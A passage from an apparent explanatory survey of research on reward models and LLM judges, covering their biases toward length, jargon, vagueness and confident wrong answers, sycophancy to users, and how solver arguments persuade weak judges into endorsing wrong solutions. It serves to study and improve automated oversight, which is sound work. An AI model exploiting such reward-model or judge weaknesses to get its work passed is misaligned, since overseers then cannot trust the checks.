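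The rewrites for vagueness change the content deliberately. GPT-4o was instructed to cover a wider range of aspects in the first rewrite without giving enough detail about any of them, and to go deeper into the most relevant one in the second. The two versions are about the same length but contain different information. A reward model that picks the vague version is therefore misjudging content rather than reacting to style, which is arguably worse than favoring bold text.

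Double rewriting does not solve this, since it cancels only the changes that occur in both directions. The human votes do help, because if the extra content made an answer better, people should have chosen it as well, and they chose the longer version only a third of the time. A reversed label is an error whatever caused it, but we can't be sure whether a reward model favored the length itself or the additional claims.

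The prompts published in the appendix repeat the instruction for removing agreeable language where the instruction for undoing list structure should appear. If GPT-4o had received that repeated instruction, both versions of each pair would have kept their structure. People and reward models both strongly preferred one of the two versions, which suggests a printing mistake, but anyone replicating the experiment should check.

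### Where the preferences came from

All four reward models were trained on the same data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in a sample of 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was recorded as the winner 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two responses with which response was chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. People were thus slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature, while the reward models were clearly more likely to choose it. The researchers conclude that the reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data.

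The reward models picked the response with more jargon 47.5% of the time, less often than it won in the training data (54.4%) but far more often than people picked it in the rewritten pairs (20.9%). There may be a simple explanation. In ordinary data, technical vocabulary can accompany quality because it often appears in answers by models that also know more, and the reward models may have carried that association over to pairs where the vocabulary no longer indicated quality. Length is harder to explain, since its correlation with human labels in the training sample was close to the one on the rewritten pairs, where people preferred the shorter version. Correlations can't establish the cause, which would require training reward models on the same data with the imbalance removed.

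### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a fix for reward models, called counterfactual data augmentation, that comes close to changing a response's style while keeping its content. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen one unchanged. If the reward model ranks the new pair wrongly because of the jargon, the loss is large, and training lowers the score the model gives to jargon. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the reward models' behavior.

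Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results differed widely between features:

| Feature | Picked by reward models before repair | Picked by people | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
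| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. For sycophancy and list structure, the reward models had not favored the feature more than people did, and training them to avoid it seems to have made the labels slightly worse. Before using this method, a developer needs to confirm with human votes that the reward model favors the feature more than people do.

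Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one training run. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank pairs correctly, fell by about 0.9%.

### Newer reward models that penalize length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some newer reward models were trained on data designed to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined five reward models. One was a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three belonged to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu and colleagues trained on their cleaned data, and the fifth came from the Allen Institute for AI.

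Fein and colleagues had a model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school math problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. If length has no effect on the grading, the original and expanded correct solutions should beat the incorrect ones equally often.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong answer | Long correct answer beats wrong answer |
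|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its 84% in the last column came entirely from favoring the longer text. The other four models favored shorter text. The Allen Institute's model scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one in about 44% of pairs, compared with 19% when the correct answer was also short. A test only for a preference for long answers would have missed the length bias in these four models.

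This experiment used a single rewrite and no human votes. If the expansion introduced mistakes into some solutions, their scores should have dropped. The effect may also be specific to wordy math. On RewardBench 2, a later and broader version of the benchmark, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer responses on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (the DeBERTa model's was 0.61). These correlations mix responses to different prompts, though, and the longer responses may have been better. These results suggest that the sign of a length bias can change from one task to another, so a fixed penalty per word would help in some cases and do harm in others.

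### Correct answers stated with doubt

To test confidence, Fein and colleagues put the same answer into two templates instead of using a rewriter. One states the answer outright, and the other begins by admitting that the speaker is not entirely sure. The objection about altered content therefore hardly applies, except that the expression of doubt is itself information.

A user who asks a question is best served by a correct answer, with or without a hedge, and a wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning. Fein and colleagues therefore propose the following order, with $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for an expression of uncertainty:

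$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Adding doubt to a correct answer made all five reward models less likely to prefer it to a plainly stated wrong answer. Across four sets of questions, the rate at which they preferred the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice math problems, the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama preferred the hedged correct answer to the confident wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. The same model scored a hedged wrong answer above the unhedged version in less than 1% of cases, although a warning is most useful when the answer is wrong.

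People may also dislike hedging, which the experiment did not test. Even so, choosing a wrong answer over a correct one because of four or five words of doubt is an error under any reasonable standard of quality. A gate that uses such scores will tend to flag cautious correct answers and pass confident mistakes, adding both false alarms and misses.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

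Retraining a reward model for every bias is expensive. Fein and colleagues instead edit its internal state. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$. To find the part that reflects wordiness, they average this vector over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$, which they call a probe. They then remove the component of $h$ that lies along it:

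$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears completely, and smaller values remove part of it.

In a simplified example, a vector has two numbers, one for wordiness and one for correctness, and the score is correctness minus half of wordiness. A short wrong answer at (1, 2) scores 1.5, while a long correct one at (5, 3) scores only 0.5. Removing the wordiness number changes the scores to 2 and 3, so the correct answer ranks higher. This also works if the reward model favors long answers, because it removes the effect of length in either direction.

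In the math experiment, removing the length probe raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on them fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is the right result for a model that couldn't do the task. The average penalty for expressions of doubt shrank from between 9 and 31 points to an effect of less than 4 points in either direction. Removing a similar set of probes reduced but did not eliminate a bias towards options at certain positions in a multiple-choice question. Reward models can have that bias even though they score each response separately, because the list of options is part of the prompt.

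Removing the length, position and uncertainty probes together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any loss of less than five points as acceptable. That limit is generous, since five points is about the gap between the best and fifth-best models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The practical gains were also small. Removing the length probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when each reward model picked the best of 64 attempts at a math problem. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved by 3.6 points, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, four of the five edited reward models selected responses that beat the original models' selections slightly more than half the time, after an adjustment for length. The edited version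 of the Allen Institute's model did worse than the original.

### Biases that resist removal

This kind of repair works only if the bias and the useful signal lie along different directions. Sycophancy is the clearest failure. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The reward models then favored the wrong answer in 24% of cases at best and 63% at worst. (This is a different kind of sycophancy from the agreeable tone in the experiment of Bharadwaj and colleagues, where reward models did no worse than people.)

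However, users are sometimes right, and a reward model that can't determine the answer does better by following them. Removing the direction for agreement affects how the model treats both correct and wrong suggestions, because following either means agreeing with the user. On one set of questions, the edit reduced the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model got wrong without a suggestion, the rate at which it followed a correct one fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on math problems, the edit raised the first rate and lowered the second.

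A check with a different method supports this explanation. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long answers from short ones using the reward model's internal vector. For the Allen Institute's model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. After they removed one direction from the vector, the AUC dropped to 0.509. Harmful agreement with the user was harder to separate from helpful agreement even before the removal, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77 across the models.

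The second resistant bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. They interpret this as a preference for familiar phrasing, but they didn't rewrite the responses, so text resembling that model's output may simply have been better.

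Other methods also edit a finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the model's last layer, which converts the internal vector to a score, and selects a different set of corrections for each new dataset. It reports average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons to correct for five features, including bold text and exclamation marks. According to the paper, the method may not extend to other features, and the LLM judges used to evaluate it may share the biases it is meant to remove. Correcting for one feature can also cause training to push responses toward another, which is the subject of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

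### Rewording both responses

A different test applies the same change to both responses in a pair. If both gain the same typos or odd punctuation, neither a person's preference between them nor a labeler's should change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench pairs, though not every change suited every pair. The changes included paraphrasing the text, putting quotation marks around it, swapping letters within words and shortening variable names in code. The paper tested ten leading reward models, three of which read both responses together and pick one. Accuracy fell substantially under many of the changes, including ordinary ones such as typos, and sometimes dropped below the 50% expected from guessing.

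The benchmark's math problems are flawed because the correct solution always presents the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats as one of their 28 changes, and accuracy dropped from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the models' apparent mathematical ability was recognition of the format. The changes also affected how the models ranked. Among the seven that score responses individually, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

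Even when a reward model still ranked the pair correctly, its scores often changed a lot. A benchmark that counts correct rankings doesn't detect this change, but it affects a gate with a fixed threshold. If paraphrasing an answer lowers its score from 1.3 to 0.8, a gate set at 1.0 will pass the original and flag the paraphrase.

Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. For a prompt $x$ and a human rating $t$, the loss is

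$$\big(r(x,y) - t\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. On the benchmark's difficult conversations, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 70.6% on the original pairs and 54.1% on the altered ones. With the additional term, the figures were 66.4% and 57.7%. The reward model became more consistent but less accurate on the original text. It also improved on kinds of alteration that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had learned more than to ignore paraphrases.

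When the two reward models each selected the best of 64 responses, the more consistent model's selections won up to 59% of comparisons, but an LLM judge decided those comparisons. The accuracy figures rely on the benchmark's existing labels, even though a machine paraphrase can change which response is better and no people voted on the altered pairs.

### Searching for unknown biases

Every experiment so far began with a feature that somebody already suspected. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favored responses with redundant spacing and responses with invented facts. The spacing is a clear artifact that a human reader would hardly notice.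 Favoring invented facts leads directly to misses, because they are part of a response's content.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) explained one reward model's scores on 50 pairs, used rewritten responses to filter out explanations that didn't hold up, and derived six candidate biases from the rest. It then had GPT-4o add each bias to rejected responses and trained reward models on the results, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to search for responses that it misjudges, so nobody has to list features first.

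These searches can suggest which preferences to investigate, but they can't show whether a preference is an error. Such a search of the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study could easily have found a strong preference for lists, but it took 300 human votes to show that people shared that preference.

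## Automated verdicts compared with human verdicts and known answers

Controlled rewrites show which features sway a labeler. A developer also needs to know how often the labeler is wrong about ordinary responses, and in which direction. Measuring this requires comparing its labels with human verdicts or known answers, and the result can depend on which is used.

### Votes and checkable answers

Frick, Li and colleagues test labelers against both human verdicts and known answers in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The first part of their benchmark contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena, each between responses from two of 20 models. A labeler gets a pair right if it picks the same response as the voter. The second part contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Each prompt comes with 32 sampled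 responses, marked correct or incorrect, and a good labeler should prefer the correct ones.

Both parts use unaltered model responses. Some other benchmarks create bad responses by damaging good ones, but the resulting pairs don't resemble those used to train reward models. Others have an LLM judge propose labels for people to confirm, which can build the judge's preferences into the test.

The table shows a few of the results, all for labelers from 2024.

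| Labeler | Agreement with voters on hard prompts | Accuracy on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini, as a judge | 66.5% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 46% |

Newer labelers probably do better, but the last row is still informative. Its name suggests a baseline that prefers the longer response. It agrees with voters more often than five trained reward models do, including one with 340 billion parameters. On checkable answers it does worse than guessing, and on programming problems its accuracy is only 31%, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. The OffsetBias model agrees with voters slightly less often than the length rule does, but has the third-best accuracy on checkable answers.

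Voters' preference for longer responses need not conflict with the experiment of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people chose the longer version only a third of the time. In ordinary pairs the longer response often has more content, whereas the experiment's rewrites were meant to add little besides length. Each label here is a single person's vote, and because people disagree, no labeler could match every vote.

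Frick and colleagues also tested whether scores on the benchmark predict how people judge models trained with each reward model. They had nine reward models choose among responses to 8,000 prompts, used the choices to train copies of a small Llama model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the trained models' responses. A reward model's agreement with individual human votes in the benchmark predicted these judgments better than its accuracy on checkable answers did. Its score on its weakest category of prompts was also a better predictor than its average score, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weak spot.

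We can't tell from either part of the benchmark whether a labeler applies a label too often or too rarely, because every error on a pair is a reversed label. To measure that, we need verdicts on single responses and separate counts of false positives and false negatives.

### Similar accuracy, different thresholds

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) publish such counts for four judges in *UDHRBench*. They wrote 1,124 questions that put pressure on the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and collected answers from four chat models. One question asks whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. A model that said yes, citing the prisoner's consent, was labeled "misaligned" because international law does not recognize consent in that situation.

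Two annotators labeled all the answers by hand. The judges then graded 3,356 answers that the annotators had found clearly aligned or clearly misaligned. The table gives the results for a prompt that named the principles of the Declaration. A false alarm is an aligned answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a misaligned answer that it passed.

| Judge | Accuracy | False alarms, as a share of aligned answers | Misses, as a share of misaligned answers |
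|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 11% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 9% | 18% |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 85% | 1% | 74% |

Fanar labeled three quarters of the misaligned answers as aligned. Its accuracy was still only slightly lower than the other graders' because about four fifths of the answers it judged were aligned.

Raad and colleagues write that every judge except GPT-4o mini missed violations more often than it wrongly flagged good answers, whatever the prompt. By raw count, this is wrong for Gemini with the shortest prompt, where it made 224 false alarms and 189 misses. But there were about twice as many aligned answers as misaligned ones, so raw counts make a judge look stricter than it is. With that prompt, Gemini wrongly flagged 10% of the aligned answers and missed 17% of the misaligned ones. Grok, Gemini and Fanar all had a higher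 rate of misses than of false alarms under each of the three prompts they were given, while GPT-4o mini's two rates were close.

Fanar's figures also exclude the answers it never judged. Its API's safety filter refused about a third of the requests, including 61% of the misaligned answers and 20% of the aligned ones. A pipeline that counted each refusal as a flag would have caught about 71% of the misaligned answers, but it would also have flagged 21% of the aligned ones. If the pipeline had dropped the refusals instead, Fanar would have appeared to flag almost no answers.

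The human labels are an imperfect reference too. The two annotators wrote the questions themselves, and they agreed on 82% of the 270 answers they both labeled, using a scale that included "partially aligned". The main comparison leaves out the partially aligned answers, which makes the judges look more accurate than they would be on the full set. Some of the judges' misses may also reflect a difference of opinion. For example, the annotators marked an answer as misaligned for supporting heavier police patrols where crime statistics are higher, a view many people hold.

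### Grading against an official answer

The judge in a study of fire regulations made the opposite kind of error. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the agency's official reply. To check the grader, two authors independently graded GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, using the official replies and the relevant statutes. They agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.88).

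People accepted 72.0 of every 100 answers, and the judge rejected 10.8 of those, a false-alarm rate of 15%. People rejected the other 28.0, and the judge accepted 0.9 of those, a miss rate of 3%. Overall, the judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, about ten percentage points fewer than people did. If its rejections went to a review queue, 28% of the queue would be answers that people had accepted.

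Chae and colleagues give no sample size with these percentages. Even if the check covered all 876 questions in their collection, the judge would have accepted only about eight wrong answers. A sample of that size would make the direction of error clear but give only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

GPT-4o was grading its own answers here. Self-preference would have made it pass too many, but it passed too few, so any self-preference was weaker than its strictness.

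The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the judge's strictness. The first is that the judge rejects accurate answers that leave out detail. The second, from a closer reading of individual cases, is that many official replies were short and the judge penalized answers for being more specific than the reply. The first explanation is also hard to reconcile with the errors in the other direction, where the judge accepted generic answers that people rejected, ones that failed to name a necessary body such as the Ministry of National Defense.

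Both explanations could hold for a judge that treats any departure from the official text as a fault. The grading prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for an answer that was both factually correct and comprehensive enough relative to the official one. An answer can be correct without being comprehensive enough, and the single digit the judge returned doesn't show which requirement the answer failed. Grading correctness and comprehensiveness separately would help settle the matter.

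### Complaints about correct tables

A judge without a reference answer can also find fault with good work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into HTML. The same model then judged the HTML against the image, giving a score out of 100 and listing up to five errors, and the converter revised the table in response. After seven rounds, a program compared every version with the table stored in the benchmark and scored the similarity of structure and content from 0 to 1.

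Kim checked 48 of the judge's complaints against the stored tables, without seeing the labels that a language model had already given them. Eight complaints were right, five were partly right, and one was impossible to verify. The stored table contradicted what the other 34 required.

Of those 34 complaints, only four described something absent from the image. Another 28 concerned real features for which the judge recommended different markup from the benchmark's, and Kim couldn't classify the remaining two. In a typical case, the converter had put a section label in the first cell of its row, as in the benchmark's stored table. After the judge flagged this as obscuring the hierarchy, the converter stretched the label across the full width of the table, and the similarity score fell.

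When the converter acted on a contradicted complaint, the score fell in 13 of 20 cases. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the true rate could be one half. Kim also drew the sample in strata, and the contradicted complaints clustered among the tables with the largest losses, so we can't use the 34 out of 48 to estimate what share of all the judge's complaints were wrong.

A control experiment further weakens the case against the judge's complaints by showing that repeated rewriting was enough to lower the scores. Kim ran the loop on financial tables without the judge's feedback, asking the converter only to improve its previous version. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, the average score fell by 0.012 both with and without the feedback.

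It is also unclear whether the judge was wrong in a way that matters to readers. The benchmark follows one convention for section labels, and nobody asked people which version they found easier to read, so some of these apparent false alarms may be improvements.

The same judge's complaints could make it look strict, but its scores often missed real differences. When two versions' similarity scores were at least 0.05 apart, it still gave both the same mark in 42% of cases on the financial tables and 24% on a more varied set. When Kim had it score the same outputs three times, all three scores matched in 69% of cases.

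### Endorsing wrong solutions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used known answers instead of human verdicts. A stronger model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The study used nearly 1,000 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, where a solution counts only if it matches the stored grid exactly.

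The judges worked in four formats. In the simplest, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In consultancy, the solver also argued for its solution. The other two formats added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree with the solution. One of these ended after the critic's opening statement, and the other, a full debate, continued with further speeches from both sides. The four formats and five solver-judge pairings gave 20 settings.

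In 14 of the 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong solutions. As with the human-rights answers, this share depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions. Between 60% and 74% of the solutions were right, so the judges had more chances to reject a right solution than to endorse a wrong one. Dividing the number of errors of each type by the number of solutions on which that error could occur gives approximate rates, shown here for three of the formats.

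| Judge and task | Solution alone: misses / false alarms | With the solver's argument: misses / false alarms | With a full debate: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 36% / 17% | 49% / 1% | 22% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 40% / 35% | 70% / 4% | 47% / 1% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 40% / 5% | 42% / 7% | 42% / 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65% / 6% | 61% / 5% | 33% / 5% |
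| Qwen3-4B, code | 32% / 21% | 38% / 16% | 43% / 12% |

Measured this way, the miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate in all 20 settings, including the six where misses made up less than 70% of the errors. The gap is not always large enough to rule out chance. Claude Opus 4.5, judging solutions alone, passed 19 of 47 wrong ones (40%) and rejected 25 of 72 right ones (35%), which is too few cases to establish that the two rates differ.

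### The effect of a one-sided argument

This leniency may arise because the solver persuades the judge to accept its work, and the puzzle results support this explanation. When the solver added an argument for its solution, Claude Opus 4.5 changed 39 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only three from acceptance to rejection. Its false-alarm rate fell from 35% to 4%, but its miss rate rose from 40% to 70%.

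The argument did more than persuade the judge, because the total number of errors fell. In terms of signal detection theory, Claude, the judge, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (its sensitivity $d'$ rose from about 0.6 to 1.2) and much more reluctant to reject answers (its criterion $c$ rose from 0.1 to 1.1). A full debate then raised $d'$ to about 2.3 and left $c$ almost unchanged. These values come from 119 puzzles, and the last $d'$ depends on a single false alarm, so only the pattern is worth taking from them.

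Persuasion can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer, but a judge can have a high miss rate without it, as both judges did on the programming problems. Qwen3.5-35B passed about 65% of the wrong programs before anyone had argued for them, and slightly fewer afterwards. gpt-oss-20B was also lenient from the start, and the argument made almost no difference.

Adding a critic improved three of the five judges by 0.14 to 0.16 over consultancy on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The other two did not measurably improve. Elasky and colleagues say a judge gains only if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says.

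gpt-oss-20B met neither condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 82% of cases under consultancy but in only 31% after a debate. With a critic in the room, it mostly summarized what the speakers had claimed. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the improvement in the judges that did benefit, and the later speeches rarely changed a verdict.

Most of the critics' own errors were also misses. They objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code, where they had typically traced the program incorrectly. A judge that accepted such an objection would raise a false alarm.

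### Prompt wording

Instructions can change the error rates, though not always as expected. The original prompt for the programming judges told them to work through an example before deciding, to treat the solver's defense as biased, to name a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed these four instructions and ran the judges again.

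For Qwen3.5-35B judging solutions alone, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The score of a larger judge from the same family hardly changed, and neither judge's score changed much when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the skeptical instructions had led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions.

Their own error counts suggest otherwise. To get macro-F1, we compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

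once with wrong solutions as the target and once with right ones, and take the average. Under the original prompt, out of every 100 solutions the judge caught 9.3 wrong ones, passed 17.0 wrong ones and rejected 4.7 right ones. That gives 0.46 for wrong solutions, 0.86 for right ones and 0.66 on average, as reported.

Removing every false alarm would, by itself, have raised the average only to about 0.71, so the judge must also have caught more of the wrong programs to reach 0.75 with the simpler prompt. The more likely causes of the lower score are therefore the two instructions that made rejection harder (the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct"). Removing the instructions one at a time would show which mattered.

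Telling a judge to be strict doesn't necessarily make it better at telling responses apart either. One of Kim's prompts told the judge to assume errors existed unless it could verify otherwise, and to use the whole range of scores. With that prompt, the judge gave equal marks to 45% of the financial-table pairs whose similarity scores clearly differed, compared with 42% under the ordinary prompt.

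Examples had a larger effect on the most lenient judge in *UDHRBench*. After Raad and colleagues added four sample verdicts to the prompt, Fanar caught 45% of the misaligned answers it judged, up from 26%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. Its criterion fell from about 1.5 to 1.0, while $d'$ rose only from 1.7 to 1.8, so the examples mainly made Fanar more likely to flag any answer. A developer could get much the same result by moving the threshold, if the judge gave usable scores.

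### Where the judge gets its standard

Automated judges without a reference answer can be too strict or too lenient. Among those without one, the judge of tables flagged correct structure as faulty, while the judges of puzzles and programs passed wrong solutions. The fire-regulation judge had an official reply to compare with and was also too strict.

A better predictor may be the source of the judge's standard for a correct response. The fire-regulation judge used the official reply and penalized answers that differed from it. The table judge seems to have used a general standard for good HTML, and it faulted tables that followed another convention. In both cases the standard came from outside the response, so a good response could fail to match it.

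A judge can endorse a wrong response if it takes its standard of correctness from that response. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the reasoning in samples of the verdicts. In at least 89% of the wrong puzzle solutions that a judge endorsed, the judge had checked the solution against the solver's rule without asking whether the rule was right. On code, the judge often ran only the test cases that the solver or critic had supplied. False alarms usually came from errors in the judge's own work, such as deriving a slightly incorrect rule and rejecting a correct grid because of it.

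The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the puzzles fit this account well. When the judge saw only the solution, it had to find a rule itself and made many false alarms. When it was also given the solver's explanation of its rule, it made few false alarms but many more misses. This is better evidence than any comparison between the studies, because the judge and the puzzles stayed the same and only the explanation changed. The classification of the reasoning is weaker evidence, because no person checked Claude's labels.

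The account also leaves out differences between the judges. Raad and colleagues gave the same four judges 711 answers that the annotators had called partially aligned, and made them choose between "aligned" and "misaligned". With identical instructions, GPT-4o mini labeled 38% of the answers aligned, Gemini 45%, Grok 53% and Fanar 91%. Adding examples to the prompt brought these rates closer together but didn't change their order.

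## When the human or reference label is the wrong one

All of these comparisons count a disagreement between a labeler and its reference as the labeler's error. But sometimes the reviewer made the mistake. In other cases a second, equally competent reviewer would have agreed with the labeler, or the labeler and the reviewer were answering different questions.

A few reviewer mistakes can greatly change a measured error rate. The gate in the earlier example flags 450 of 500 bad responses and 950 of 9,500 good ones. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of the bad responses and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the gate's. The reviewer then rejects 640 responses, of which 450 are bad and 190 are good. The gate passed 45 of those bad responses and correctly passed 171 of the good ones. It therefore appears to have missed 216 of 640 bad responses,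 or 34%, although its true miss rate is 10%. The measured false-alarm rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%.

More generally, let $F$ and $M$ be the gate's true false-alarm and miss rates. If a share $u$ of the responses that the reviewer rejects are good, and a share $v$ of those that the reviewer accepts are bad, the measured rates are

$$F' = (1-v)F + v(1-M), \qquad M' = (1-u)M + u(1-F)$$

In the example, $v$ is about 0.5% and $u$ is about 30%. When good responses far outnumber bad ones, even rare wrongful rejections make up a large share of the reviewer's rejections, so the measured miss rate is distorted most.

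Mistakes that the reviewer and the gate share have the opposite effect. If the reviewer also accepted the 50 bad responses that the gate passed, and made no other mistakes, the measured miss rate would be zero.

### Flags that caught a different error

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when an answer contradicts its sources. Each question came with a set of supporting passages, and a language model changed one fact throughout each set. In one set, attendance at women's professional basketball games rose by 35% instead of 48%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged each answer against the original passages, with instructions to flag any factual error.

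The reference label, assigned by GPT-5.4, which could see the alteration, recorded only whether the answer had adopted the planted falsehood. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided it, the flag counted as a false alarm. Judges did this in 209 of 1,087 verdicts, an apparent false-alarm rate of 19%.

One person then checked 25 of these flags against the original passages, and none proved to be a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had flagged a different, real error. In two the answer had adopted the planted claim, so the reference label was wrong, and the last case was unclear. One of the 22 answers responded to a question about how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected lease accounting. It avoided the planted claim but credited the SEC with the effects of a rule that the source attributes to the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

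Although none of the 25 sampled flags was a genuine false alarm, the true share could still be as high as about 12%. If that limit held for all 209 flags, the judges' false-alarm rate would be at most about 3%. But Selvam and Ghosh selected cases by type to find out what caused the flags, so the sample can't give a reliable overall rate.

The reviewer also applied a strict standard. Most of the 209 flags concerned responses that declined to answer or reported conflicting evidence. One such response noted that some passages said National Dog Month promotes dog adoption while others said it discourages adoption. This was true of the altered passages but not of the originals. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that under another convention some of these flags would be by-products of the experiment, though still not false alarms.

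If the reference covers fewer faults than the labeler checks for, the measured false-alarm rate will be too high. Some of the apparent false alarms in Kim's table study may have a similar cause. If the reference covers more faults than the labeler checks for, the measured miss rate will be too high. For example, if a labeler checks only facts and the reviewer who supplies the reference also rejects rude answers, every rude but accurate answer will count as a miss.

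### Suspect labels in a preference benchmark

HH-RLHF is a public collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the collection's 8,552 test pairs for wrong labels. Their method assumes that similar pairs should have consistent labels.

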